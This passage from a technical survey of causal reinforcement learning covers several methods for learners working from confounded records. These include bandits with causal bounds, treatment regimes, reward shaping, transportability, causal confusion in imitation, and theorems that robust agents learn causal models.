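The method builds on UCB, which scores each action by its average reward plus a margin. In round t, the score of action x is

average reward of x so far + √(2 ln t / N(x)),

where N(x) is the number of times the learner has tried x. Suppose that after 100 patients, 32 of the 80 on treatment 0 have recovered and 2 of the 20 on treatment 1. The scores are 0.40 + 0.34 = 0.74 and 0.10 + 0.68 = 0.78, so the next patient gets treatment 1, even though it looks worse. The score is a plausible upper limit on the true recovery rate. If the treatment really is that good, trying it pays off. If not, more trials will lower its score.

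### Treating records as experiments

The obvious way to use old records is to add them to the learner's averages and counts as if they were its own trials. This works well when there are no hidden confounders, and with enough records the learner would find the best treatment almost at once.

Bareinboim and colleagues tested adding confounded records to a learner's data in a version of the clinic where treatment 0 cures 40% of patients and treatment 1 cures 30%. Because the physician chose treatments by age, the recorded recovery rates are 0% for treatment 0 and 37.5% for treatment 1. With 5,000 of these records added, the learner favoured treatment 1, and its estimates were still biased at the end of the 10,000 rounds. A learner that started with no data soon had accurate estimates and found the better treatment.

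The bias persists because the margin in the formula grows very slowly. About 1,000 of the records are for treatment 0, and none of those patients recovered, so the score of treatment 0 is just its margin. Even in round 10,000, this score is only about 0.14, while the score of treatment 1 stays above 0.3. The learner therefore never tries treatment 0 in those 10,000 rounds and loses an expected 0.1 recoveries per round, or 1,000 in total. It would first try treatment 0 after more than 10¹⁹ rounds.

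The learner could have detected a problem by comparing its own patients with the recorded ones, but plain pooling does not include this comparison. On treatment 1, its own patients recover 30% of the time and the recorded patients 37.5%, a difference that a few hundred trials would reveal.

### Bounds that hold whatever the hidden factor is

To derive a causal bound for treatment x, split the patients into those who got x in the record and those who got something else:

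E[Y | do(x)] = E[Y | x] P(x) + E[Yₓ | not x] (1 − P(x)),

where Yₓ is the outcome a patient would have had on treatment x. The record contains everything on the right except E[Yₓ | not x], the average result that x would have had for the patients who didn't get it. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does this average. Setting it to 0 and then to 1 gives

E[Y | x] P(x) ≤ E[Y | do(x)] ≤ E[Y | x] P(x) + 1 − P(x).

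These are called the natural bounds, and Bareinboim and colleagues trace them to Charles Manski's 1990 work. Their width is 1 − P(x), so a treatment the physician rarely used has a wide interval. No narrower interval is possible without further data or assumptions.

The learner then runs UCB as usual, but clips every score to the treatment's interval:

clipped score = min(max(score, lower bound), upper bound).

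The upper bound has most of the effect, because a UCB score is rarely below the true rate and so rarely below the lower bound. Causal-DQN, the Atari method in the previous section, used the lower end of the interval instead. It had to be cautious because it couldn't test its estimates by acting, whereas an online learner can be optimistic because its own trials will correct estimates that are too high.

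### Two versions of the clinic

The table compares a version of the clinic where the gap between the treatments is 0.1 with the original, where the gap is 0.3. The last two rows give upper limits on expected cumulative regret over 10,000 rounds.

| | Gap of 0.3 | Gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| True recovery rates, treatments 0 and 1 | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.4 and 0.3 |
| Recorded recovery rates | 0 and 0.125 | 0 and 0.375 |
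| Causal bound for treatment 0 | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 |
| Causal bound for treatment 1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Regret guarantee for UCB | 247 | 737 |
| Regret guarantee for clipped UCB | 1.3 | 737 |

When the gap is 0.3, the clipped scores start at 0.8 for treatment 0 and 0.3 for treatment 1, so the learner begins with treatment 0. Treatment 0's score falls towards 0.4 as results come in but rarely drops below 0.3, so the learner hardly ever tries treatment 1.

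The learner could not have settled this from the records alone, because the second clinic from the first section has the same records but treatment 0 never works there. In that clinic, about 100 failures would bring treatment 0's score below 0.3, and the learner would move on to treatment 1.

With two treatments and a gap of Δ, the guarantee for ordinary UCB is

regret ≤ 8 ln T / Δ + (1 + π²/3) Δ.

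If the worse treatment's upper bound is below the better one's true rate, clipping removes the first term. For T = 10,000 and Δ = 0.3, that term is about 245.6 and the second is 1.3. When Δ = 0.1, the upper bound for treatment 1 is 0.5, which is above the better treatment's true rate of 0.4, so both terms remain and the records don't help.

In Bareinboim and colleagues' simulations, the clipped learner settled on treatment 0 almost immediately when the gap was 0.3. When the gap was 0.1, the learner's regret was nearly the same as ordinary UCB's. Treating the records as experimental data gave the worst results.

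In this clinic, clipping helps only if the gap is larger than 0.2. The learner needs the least help in that case, because large gaps are easy to detect.

### Which records are useful

When the reward is 0 or 1, the upper bound for a treatment equals 1 minus the share of all recorded patients who got that treatment and did not recover. The records rule a treatment out only if this share is larger than the failure rate of the best treatment, which is 60% in the clinic. They therefore rule out treatment 1 when the gap is 0.3, because patients who got it and did not recover make up 70% of the records, but not when the gap is 0.1, because the share is then 50%.

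This severely limits the method when there are many actions. The shares can't add up to more than 1, so if the best treatment fails 60% of the time, the records can rule out at most one of the others, however many there are. The records also rule out nothing if the physicians who made them used what they saw so well that their patients recovered, on average, at least as often as they would have on the best single treatment.

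Extra knowledge can narrow the bounds. *Efficient Transfer Learning via Causal Bounds* (Gong, You and Zhang, 2023) searches over all causal models that fit both the records and any other known facts, such as how common a hidden genetic trait is in the population. It takes the highest and lowest effects among these models as the bounds.

Bounds can also apply to goals other than average reward. *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) computes them for conditional value at risk, the average over the worst outcomes, and shows that regret can be zero or constant when the bounds are informative enough. It includes a case study on emotion regulation in mobile health.

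### When the bounds themselves contain errors

With exact bounds, clipping never lowers the best treatment's score below its true rate, because that rate lies within the bounds regardless of the hidden factor. The regret guarantee is therefore never worse than that of ordinary UCB, so in this sense there is no negative transfer. This also requires the records and the trials to involve the same population, and the range of possible rewards to be known.

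But a real clinic has to estimate the bounds from a limited number of records. Suppose 96% of recorded patients got treatment A and half of them recovered, so A's true recovery rate is between 0.48 and 0.52. Suppose also that the true rate is 0.50 for A and 0.48 for the alternative. With only 400 records, there is about a 5% chance that the estimated upper bound for A is below 0.48. Clipping would then hold A's score below the alternative's, and the learner would settle on the worse treatment and never correct the mistake, losing an average of 0.02 recoveries per round. With 5,000 records, the estimated bound would almost never be that low.

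Gong and colleagues give a safer algorithm for learners that know how large the error in each bound might be. It drops an action only if the action's upper bound, plus the possible error, is below some other action's lower bound, minus its possible error. It gives each remaining action the smaller of two scores. One is the ordinary UCB score, and the other treats the estimated upper bound as if it were the average of 1/ε² earlier trials, where ε is the possible error. An error of 0.02, for example, gives the bound the weight of 2,500 trials. Real trials gradually outweigh the estimated bound, so a low estimate can't keep an action's score too low forever.

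Up to a constant factor, the regret from an inferior action is at most

max(0, σ² ln T − (μ* − h)² / ε²) / Δ,

where μ* is the best action's true reward, h is the inferior action's true upper bound, Δ is the gap between their rewards, and σ² is the largest variance that the bounds allow. The subtracted part applies only if h is below μ*. In the clinic with a gap of 0.3, μ* − h is 0.1 and σ² ln T is about 2, so any error below about 0.07 is small enough to bring the expression to zero. When h is above μ*, even perfectly accurate bounds don't reduce the number of trials.

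Gong and colleagues also prove that the benefit from exact bounds can't be much larger. Any algorithm that works across all problems consistent with the bounds must still explore the inferior actions whose upper bounds exceed μ*, and its regret grows at the same rate as their algorithm's.

### Treatments in several stages

Doctors often adjust a treatment as the patient responds. A dynamic treatment regime is a sequence of decision rules, one per stage, that set each treatment based on the patient's history so far. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2019) gives an online algorithm for learning such a regime and derives causal bounds that let the algorithm use confounded records.

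For the first stage, the bounds are the natural ones, with the patient's next condition as the outcome:

P(s₂, x₁ | s₁) ≤ P(s₂ | s₁, do(x₁)) ≤ P(s₂, x₁ | s₁) + 1 − P(x₁ | s₁),

where s₁ and s₂ are the patient's first and second conditions and x₁ is the first treatment. Later bounds must also allow for uncertainty about how many patients would have reached that stage under the new policy. Bareinboim and colleagues work these out for a simulated two-stage problem in which every condition and treatment is 0 or 1:

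| Quantity | True value | Causal bound |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of condition 1 next, from condition 1 on treatment 1 | 0.574 | 0.566 to 0.581 |
| Chance of condition 1 next, from condition 1 on treatment 0 | 0.550 | 0.009 to 0.993 |
| Final reward after condition 1, treatment 1, condition 0, treatment 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 to 0.242 |
| Final reward after condition 1, treatment 0, condition 1, treatment 0 | 0.215 | 0.000 to 0.999 |

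The first interval is narrow because the recorded physician gave treatment 1 to over 98% of patients in condition 1. For the same reason, the records contain almost no information about treatment 0 for those patients.

For each new patient, the learner considers every model that fits both its own trials and the bounds. It finds the policy that would earn the most in the most favourable of these models, follows it, and updates its data. The guarantee on cumulative regret is

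289 H² D ln T / Δ + π²/6,

where H is the number of stages and D the number of possible combinations of conditions and treatments. Δ is the smallest gap between the best policy and any inferior policy that the bounds don't rule out. Without records, Δ is the smallest gap to any inferior policy. The guarantee therefore improves only when the records rule out the closest competitors.

The guarantee is too loose to be numerically useful here. With H = 2, D = 16 and 10,000 patients, the first term is at least 170,000, but a learner can lose at most 1 per patient, or 10,000 in total. The formula gives no useful limit until there are well over 200,000 patients.

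The simulations are better evidence. In one version of the problem, the upper bound on an inferior policy's value was 0.628, below the best policy's value of 0.676, and the learner that used the records had much lower regret. In another, the upper bound was 0.988, above the best policy's value, and the records made no difference.

A causal diagram can reduce the number of combinations of conditions and treatments the learner has to explore. *Designing Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zhang, 2020) shows that the regret can then be exponentially smaller than the total number of combinations. The paper also uses confounded records to speed up learning.

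*Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (2020), by Wang, Yang and Wang, presents deconfounded optimistic value iteration. This method first adjusts the records for confounding, then gives the agent a bonus for exploring wherever the adjusted records and its own trials leave uncertainty. Its regret is the best achievable without records, multiplied by a factor that approaches zero as the adjusted records become more informative. This guarantee is stronger than that of clipping, but it depends on a valid adjustment, such as those in the previous section, while clipping needs only an interval.

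### Turning bounds into hints along the way

An agent in a long task may get little useful feedback until near the end. Reward shaping adds small rewards along the way, but badly chosen ones can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. The standard safeguard is to give every state s a potential φ(s) and change the reward to

new reward = reward + φ(next state) − φ(current state).

If the final potential is zero, the amounts added to the reward over an episode sum to −φ(first state) whatever the agent does, so they change how fast the agent learns but not which policy is best. A good potential is the highest total reward obtainable from each state, which the agent doesn't know before training.

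Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, compute an upper bound on it from confounded records. Their equation is the optimistic counterpart of the one in Causal-DQN:

V(s) = max over x of { P(x | s) × [recorded reward + expected V(next state)] + P(not x | s) × [highest possible reward + highest V of any next state] }.

If there are several sets of records, the learner takes the lowest bound for each state, since all of them are valid.

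They illustrate this with a robot walking down a hallway. The robot can be stable or unstable, and it chooses between small and big steps. When it is unstable, the right step size depends on a hidden factor that the demonstrators can see. One demonstrator always uses this information well, and the other always does the opposite. The table shows the value of each state at the start of the hallway.

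| Source of the values | Unstable | Stable | Added reward for becoming stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| True best values for the robot | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Skilled demonstrator's records | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Unskilled demonstrator's records | −23 | −42 | −19 |
| Causal upper bounds from both | 9.0 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

Taken at face value, one set of records gives no reason to become stable, and the other gives a strong reason not to. The causal bounds are far too high, but they put the two states in the right order, which is what matters for shaping. In other problems they may get the order wrong, because one state's bound may be much looser than another's.

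Li and colleagues also prove a regret bound for a version of Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action in each state. For state-action pairs that the potentials help to identify as poor choices, the bound grows with H⁵ instead of H⁶, where H is the length of an episode. With ten-step episodes, that is a tenfold reduction for those pairs. However, they note that a newer Q-learning variant already achieves H⁵, so the records bring the older algorithm level with it.

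They tested the method in small grid worlds where wind pushes the agent around, sometimes into lava. The demonstrators could sense the wind, but the learner couldn't. In two of the worlds, one demonstrator took a risky northern route only when the air was still, so the records made the route look safer than it was. In a third, two of the three coins were traps for anyone who couldn't sense the wind. Shaping with the causal bounds led to the right policy efficiently in all three worlds, while shaping with the minimum, maximum or average recorded values slowed learning. In an empty world with no lava, all the shaping methods did about equally well.

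The unshaped learner did badly everywhere, but Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to its assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and to starting values that were too high. So the comparison with the other shaping methods is more informative.

### Robots with missing sensors

*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) extends the method to simulated robots with continuous movements. The researchers created 18 tasks by removing one or more sensor readings from both the recorded data and the new agent's observations, although the recorded agents had used them. One comparison method builds its potentials with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard offline method that assumes no hidden confounders. Another uses no records but has a recurrent network, which remembers earlier observations. The table shows a selection of the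 best average scores.

| Robot and missing sensors | No shaping | CQL shaping | Causal shaping | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, thigh angle | 1,450 | 1,096 | 2,762 | 2,432 |
| Hopper, torso and joint angles | 304 | 557 | 305 | 460 |
| Hopper, rotation speeds | 372 | 422 | 1,442 | 3,468 |
| Cheetah, angle of front tip | 2,013 | 2,039 | 2,055 | 7,957 |
| Walker, forward speed | 3,640 | 3,766 | 4,295 | 1,105 |
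| Ant, forward speed | 3,084 | 2,792 | 3,389 | 994 |
| Ant, a torso rotation speed | 3,750 | 3,190 | 2,963 | 1,225 |
| Median of all 18, relative to no shaping | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.09 | 0.89 |
| Mean of all 18, relative to no shaping | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.29 | 1.93 |

CQL shaping is an example of negative transfer in trained agents, since its typical result was 15% worse than using no records. Causal shaping scored higher than no shaping on 15 of the 18 tasks, though often by very little. Its mean of 1.29 would fall to 1.14 without the task of the hopper without rotation speeds. Results also varied widely between the five training runs. For the hopper without its thigh angle, the standard deviations were 1,123 without shaping and 836 with it.

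The gain tended to be larger when the missing sensor was more closely related to future reward, unless losing it made the task impossible. Without its torso and joint angles, the hopper learned almost nothing with any method. Potentials from expert records worked best, but potentials from mediocre or poor records were also better than no shaping.

The recurrent network's results suggest that confounding was only part of the problem. A robot with a missing sensor also lacks information when it acts, and shaping during training can't supply that information. An agent with a memory can sometimes recover it, for example by estimating speed from successive positions. The recurrent network had the highest score on five tasks but failed on several of the more complex robots. The main comparison doesn't include an agent with both a memory and causal shaping.

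The theory also applies only loosely here. To handle continuous movements, Juliani and colleagues replace the best action in the equation with an average over the demonstrator's actions, and the best next state overall with the best one nearby. The resulting potential may no longer be an upper bound. It still can't change which policy is best, but it can slow learning, and causal shaping scored lower than no shaping on three tasks.

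### Protection without a causal model

*Turning Sand to Gold* (Fiskus and Shaham, 2025) uses the term "causal bound" differently. Its bound limits an agent's training error on data from its current policy, and the proof assumes no hidden confounders. The method stores the value network's old predictions and penalises the new network for departing from them. Fiskus and Shaham report large gains on Atari games and simulated robots, with up to 2,427% more reward. The method reuses the agent's own experience, so it does not protect against misleading records from someone else.

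A learner can guard against misleading records without modelling why they mislead. Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, study records from an environment that may differ from the one where the learner acts. Their algorithm keeps two estimates of how the environment works, one from its own trials and one that also includes the records, and uses whichever is more reliable at that point. Its regret bound is never worse than the bound for the same algorithm without records, and is better when the records are plentiful, varied and from a similar environment. In simulations, the algorithm did much better than a purely online learner when the environments were similar, and no worse when they were very different.

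This protection requires a known limit on how much the two environments differ. A clinic could treat confounding as such a difference, but it would need to know how large the bias might be. When the gap is 0.3, the recorded rates are wrong by 0.4 for treatment 0 and by 0.025 for treatment 1. A single limit for both would have to be at least 0.4. Treatment 1's true rate could then be as high as 0.525, so the clinic couldn't rule it out. The natural bounds give a separate limit for each treatment, calculated from the records alone. Under these bounds, treatment 1's true rate is at most 0.175 above its recorded rate, which is low enough for the clinic to rule it out once trials have shown how well treatment 0 works.

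However, the natural bounds account only for hidden confounding. If the recorded patients came from another city or decade, the true rate for new patients could lie outside the interval, and clipping could cause negative transfer. Zhang and Sinclair's method allows for such differences if someone can put a limit on their size. Gong and colleagues' safe algorithm can use intervals that account for either problem, including the recorded average plus or minus a known limit on the difference between populations.

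## Which knowledge survives a change of environment

A causal diagram divides the environment into parts that can change separately, so a learner can use knowledge of which parts have changed and which have not. A clinic usually has some of this knowledge. It may know that its patients are older than the recorded ones, or worse at remembering their tablets, but that the drug works the same way in the body. If it knew only a limit on how much its patients differ from the recorded ones, it would have to treat everything in the records as equally doubtful.

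### Changing one mechanism and keeping the rest

In a causal model without hidden confounders, the joint probability is the product of the factors P(variable | its direct causes), which are called causal mechanisms. An intervention changes only one mechanism. A correlation usually depends on several mechanisms, so changing one can shift many correlations. Deng and colleagues point out that a statistical model specifies one distribution, while a causal model specifies one for every possible intervention.

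The assumption that real changes affect only a few mechanisms is reasonable when someone moves a sensor, but less so when a new hospital has different patients, staff and equipment.

Suppose a clinic treats high blood pressure with tablets or injections. Treatment helps only by bringing blood pressure down to a target, and there is no confounding. Patients have a 70% chance of recovery if they reach the target and a 30% chance if they don't. The clinic then opens a branch in a second town, where people often forget their tablets.

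| Treatment | Reach target, first town | Recover, first town | Reach target, second town | Recover, second town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets | 80% | 62% | 40% | 46% |
| Injections | 60% | 54% | 60% | 54% |

The branch should use injections, even though tablets are the best policy in the first town. To find this out, it only has to measure how often tablets now work on blood pressure, which responds within weeks, whereas recovery might take months to observe. It can then reuse the two recovery rates to calculate that 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46% of patients on tablets would recover.

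### Marking what differs

A selection diagram adds a square node for each mechanism that may differ between two settings, with an arrow into the variable that the mechanism determines. In the example, a square node points at blood pressure. Leaving out a square node is the stronger assumption, because the mechanism must then be the same in both settings.

Transportability theory, which Pearl and Bareinboim introduced in 2011, uses such diagrams to work out when data from one setting determine an effect in another. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, restate its basic criterion. Remove all arrows into the action A. If a set of variables Z then blocks every path between the square nodes and the outcome Y,

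P*(y | do(a), z) = P(y | do(a), z),

where the star marks the new setting. If two towns differ only in their residents' ages, for example, the effect of a drug within each age group carries over, and the new town needs only its own age distribution.

How much a change matters depends on where it occurs. If two hospitals differ only in how doctors choose treatments, the treatments have the same effects in both, because an intervention replaces the doctors' choice. If only the mix of patients changes, the best treatment for each type of patient stays the same, though the old records may contain few patients of a type that is common in the new hospital. If the mechanism that produces outcomes changes, the best treatment can change even for identical patients.

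### Combining two confounded records

Sometimes no single source matches the new setting, but several do between them. Suppose patients in hospital 1 respond differently to the drug, but blood pressure affects their recovery in the same way as in the new hospital. In hospital 2, the drug response matches but the aftercare differs. With W for blood pressure, the expected reward of treatment a in the new hospital is

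Σ E₁(Y | do(w), do(a)) × P₂(w | do(a)),

where the sum runs over w and the subscripts show which hospital supplies each part.

Both parts are effects of interventions, so they can't be estimated directly from confounded records. Liao and colleagues recover them with the instruments and proxies described earlier, and need instruments for both the treatment and W to recover the first part. They then choose the policy with the best worst-case value across all the models that fit the data well enough.

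For one-step problems with simple function classes, the gap to the best policy shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the size of the smallest dataset. This guarantee holds only if the instruments are valid and informative, the data cover what the best policy would do, and the list of mechanisms that differ between environments is correct.

Liao and colleagues tested the method on small simulated problems designed to meet all of these conditions. In the one-step test, W influences the reward but the action doesn't influence W. The table shows the typical error in the estimated rewards.

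| Method | Error with many records |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.085 at 16,000 records per source, still falling |
| Instruments, but only the source with the right reward mechanism | levels off near 0.24 |
| Both sources combined correctly, without instruments | levels off near 0.30 |
| All records pooled, with no adjustment | levels off near 0.31 |
| Instruments, but only the source with the wrong reward mechanism | levels off near 0.37 |

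With 250 records per source, the full method's error was about 1.7, far above the levels where the other methods' errors settled. A learner with few records may therefore do better with a simpler, slightly biased method.

A five-step version with four states gave similar results. The full method's policy fell short of the best one by 0.119 with 1,000 recorded episodes per source and by 0.005 with 32,000. Pooling the records left a gap of about 0.44 however many records there were. The bias of the simpler methods built up over longer episodes. But either half of the method alone removed most of the 0.44 gap. Combining the sources correctly without instruments left a gap of about 0.055, and using instruments with only the source that had the right reward mechanism left 0.02 to 0.04.

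### When more information makes an imitator worse

An agent can also change its environment just by taking over from the person it learned from. One example is the imitation program from an earlier section that brakes only when the car's own brake light is on. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains why ordinary tests miss this mistake. In held-out recordings, the light still predicts the driver's braking, so the program scores well. Once the program is driving, the light comes on only when the program brakes, so it never starts braking.

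The telltale symptom is that an imitator predicts better but acts worse when it gets more information. de Haan and colleagues point to another group's results from a realistic driving game, in which one policy saw the car's recent path and the other didn't:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
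| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

They reproduced the problem in five simpler tasks by adding the demonstrator's previous action to what the imitator sees. In the three Atari games, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Imitators with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it, or never caught up. In Pong, the imitators that saw the previous action predicted the demonstrator's moves better but scored fewer points.

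### Testing which inputs matter

The remedy is to find out which inputs actually cause the expert's actions. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible answers, more than a billion for 30 inputs, so de Haan and colleagues don't train a separate policy for each. Their method has two stages:

1. Train a single network on the demonstrations while hiding a random subset of the inputs each time, and tell the network which ones are hidden. It then contains a policy for every subset.
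2. Run the policies for different subsets and record the total reward of each episode. Fit a linear regression that gives every input a weight, favour subsets with highly weighted inputs in later episodes, and keep the best subset.

If an expert is available, the second stage can instead ask what the expert would do in the situations where the policies disagree most.

The reward-based version found the right inputs on two tasks, driving a car up a hill and controlling a hopping robot. Within tens of episodes, it performed nearly as well as an imitator that never saw the misleading input. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains an agent until its behaviour resembles the demonstrations, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on the hopping robot. The version with expert queries did better than DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks the expert about situations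 the imitator reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to match it on the car task and tens of thousands on the robot task.

For the Atari games, another network first compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. The reward-based version then removed the harm caused by the extra input in two of the three games and reduced it in the third. Expert queries didn't help there.

The comparison with GAIL gives the new method an advantage, because the new method uses the game's reward and GAIL does not. The method also relies on each input describing a single quantity. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the inputs of the car task so that each mixed several quantities, the average reward fell from −137 to −145 with reward-based testing, and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. They acknowledge that they tested the method only in simplified settings.

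Later methods avoid some of these requirements. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) needs no contact with the environment during training, but it deals only with imitators that copy the previous action. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) needs neither rewards nor expert queries, but the developer must be able to choose where an episode starts. On two simple control tasks, it performed almost as well as an imitator whose misleading inputs the researchers had removed by hand. *GABRIL* (2025) trains the imitator to attend to the parts of the screen a person looked at.

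The same confusion can affect a reward function learned from people's preferences. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which the learned reward depended on the wrong features even after training on many comparisons.

### Looking for what stays the same

In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to make coffee in a kitchen where the cup always stands next to a bowl. It may learn to reach for a spot beside the bowl, and more data from that kitchen won't correct this, though data from several kitchens might. Invariance-based methods compare environments and favour inputs whose relationship to the right answer is the same in all of them. Invariant risk minimisation, for example, looks for a summary of the inputs for which the same prediction rule is best in every training environment.

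The causal argument for this is that a variable's mechanism stays the same when other variables change. Predictions from all of a variable's direct causes therefore remain valid, while predictions from its effects or other correlated variables may not. However, a predictor that is stable in every training environment isn't necessarily a cause, because a misleading cue can happen to be stable in all of them too.

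A simplified version of the coffee task shows how this compares with plain training on the pooled data. Suppose the robot must rely on one of two cues, a blurry view of the cup or the position of the bowl:

| Cue | Kitchen 1 | Kitchen 2 | Average | New kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View of the cup | 75% correct | 75% correct | 75% | 75% |
| Position of the bowl | 90% correct | 80% correct | 85% | 10% |

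Plain training selects the bowl, which has the higher average, and fails in the new kitchen. An invariance-based method selects the cup because the bowl's reliability varies, but it is ten points less accurate than plain training in the two original kitchens.

Plain training also avoids the mistake if the data are varied enough. Adding two kitchens in which the bowl is right 10% and 20% of the time lowers its average to 50%, so plain training chooses the cup too. The invariance-based method has the advantage of needing only a detectable difference between environments, not data in which the misleading cue fails often. But with 50 attempts per kitchen, the difference between 90% and 80% is only about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could easily hide it. If the bowl were right 90% of the time in both original kitchens, neither method would avoid the mistake.

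In Ghosh's world-model experiments, more random actions improved predictions in unfamiliar conditions. This result supports collecting varied data first, though the experiments didn't include an invariance-based method.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, ask whether an agent that adapts to enough changes must have learned a causal model, however its developers trained it. They consider an agent that makes one decision, based on what it observes, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and on variables in its environment. They make these assumptions:

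- The decision doesn't affect any environment variable that influences the utility. Diagnosing a patient can meet this condition, but steering a robot doesn't.
- No single policy is best for every possible distribution of the environment's variables.
- The agent has low regret after every local intervention on the environment's variables and after every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing, shifting or flipping its value.
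- The utility function is known, and the variables include all common causes.

The agent may know which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so the result also covers agents that adapt without being told.

If the agent always acts optimally, its choices under all these changes determine the causal diagram and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility, including variables the agent never observes. If its regret is at most δ, its choices determine an approximate model, which may lack arrows with weak effects. The model's errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. There are exceptions, such as when one variable changes only the spread of a second and the utility depends only on the second variable's average, but they require exact coincidences in the numbers.

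### Reading a probability from a change of mind

The proof reconstructs the model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a program predicts whether a patient will have a fever and gets a utility of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A researcher wants to know p, the chance of a fever if nobody gives the patient a certain drug, but can only watch the program's predictions. The program predicts a fever when told that the patient won't get the drug, so p must be at least 1/2.

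The researcher then describes a mixture to the program. With probability q, nobody gives the drug. Otherwise, someone brings the patient's temperature down to normal. Predicting a fever is now right with probability qp, and predicting no fever with probability 1 − qp. An optimal program switches between the two predictions where these are equal, at

q = 1/(2p).

If it switches at q = 0.625, p is 0.8. The researcher can do the same for patients who get the drug, this time mixing in cases where someone raises the temperature. If their chance of fever turns out to be 0.3, the drug affects fever and the diagram needs an arrow from the drug to fever. The full proof repeats this one variable at a time while holding the others fixed, working backwards from the variables that directly affect the utility.

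A program with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch a little too early or too late. The researcher would then estimate that p is between 0.76 and 0.84, and could miss the effect of a drug that changed the chance of fever by only two percentage points.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. Together, the two results make adapting to all such changes equivalent to knowing the causal model. This equivalence makes sense because the agent must respond well to every possible intervention, and a causal model predicts the effects of interventions. It is more surprising that a single decision reveals so much, including how hidden variables affect each other.

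Richens and Everitt's result requires far more robustness than any ordinary agent has. A doctor can adapt to a new ward without being able to adapt to every conceivable change in every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to learn only part of the model. They also assume that the agent's decision doesn't change the state, which excludes most reinforcement learning, though they expect the proof to extend to cases where it does.

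### What an agent with many goals must have learned

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for agents that act over many steps. The environment stays the same, but the agent must achieve many different goals in it. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, and that the agent observes the full state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

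The agent's policy alone is then enough to recover the environment's transition probabilities. To find the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′, the procedure gives the agent a choice between two goals. Both require it to go to s, take action a, return to s and repeat this n times. The agent achieves the first goal if the action leads to s′ at most r times, and the second if it does so more than r times.

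When r is small, an optimal agent bets on "more than r". As r rises, it switches to "at most r" around the median number of successes, which is close to nP. If n is 100 and the agent switches at about r = 30, P is about 0.3. For agents that aren't optimal, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.3, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, this limit is about 0.07. For small δ and large n, the error falls faster, on the order of δ/√n + 1/n. Even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences of subgoals, but it may know little about rare events. With P = 0.001 and the same n and δ, the limit is almost 0.005, nearly five times P.

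Agents that optimize only for the next step don't need a model of the environment's transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal for all one-step goals even though no useful bounds on those probabilities can be derived from its policy. The agent only has to pick the action most likely to produce the desired result, which doesn't require estimating how likely that result is.

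An experiment tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents violated the theorem's assumption because each failed completely at some goals. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Recovering a model this way from an agent in a large, partly hidden environment would be much harder.

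Adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals does. Suppose the state contains two variables, X and Y, and X affects Y within the same time step. An agent with the correct transition probabilities can plan for any goal without knowing whether X affects Y or Y affects X. If someone sets Y from outside, the agent needs to know the direction, because X changes only if Y affects it.

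### Whether to build the knowledge in

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, and that this favours designs with an explicit world model. The proof only partly supports the second claim. It removes one reason to avoid explicit models, the hope that an agent could avoid the difficulty of learning how the environment works. But it applies equally to agents trained without an explicit model, which must acquire the same information if they become capable enough. It also shows only that an agent's policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

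Neither theorem compares training methods, so neither implies that an agent with a hand-drawn diagram will learn faster or become more robust than one trained on varied experience. The agent described earlier that trained on thousands of small causal puzzles learned to investigate causes without a diagram. A diagram helps only if it is accurate and the rest of the agent uses it well.

The case for building knowledge into a program is stronger when the training data can't supply it. Richens and Everitt give the example of a program that learns to predict a label from a feature. If its records are equally compatible with the label causing the feature and the feature causing the label, no training method can guarantee good predictions after every change to either one. Someone has to provide experiments, data from other environments, or an assumption about which causes the other. A hospital that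 can't experiment may have only the assumption, and its program's robustness will then depend on whether that assumption is correct.

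## Reading an agent's incentives from a causal diagram

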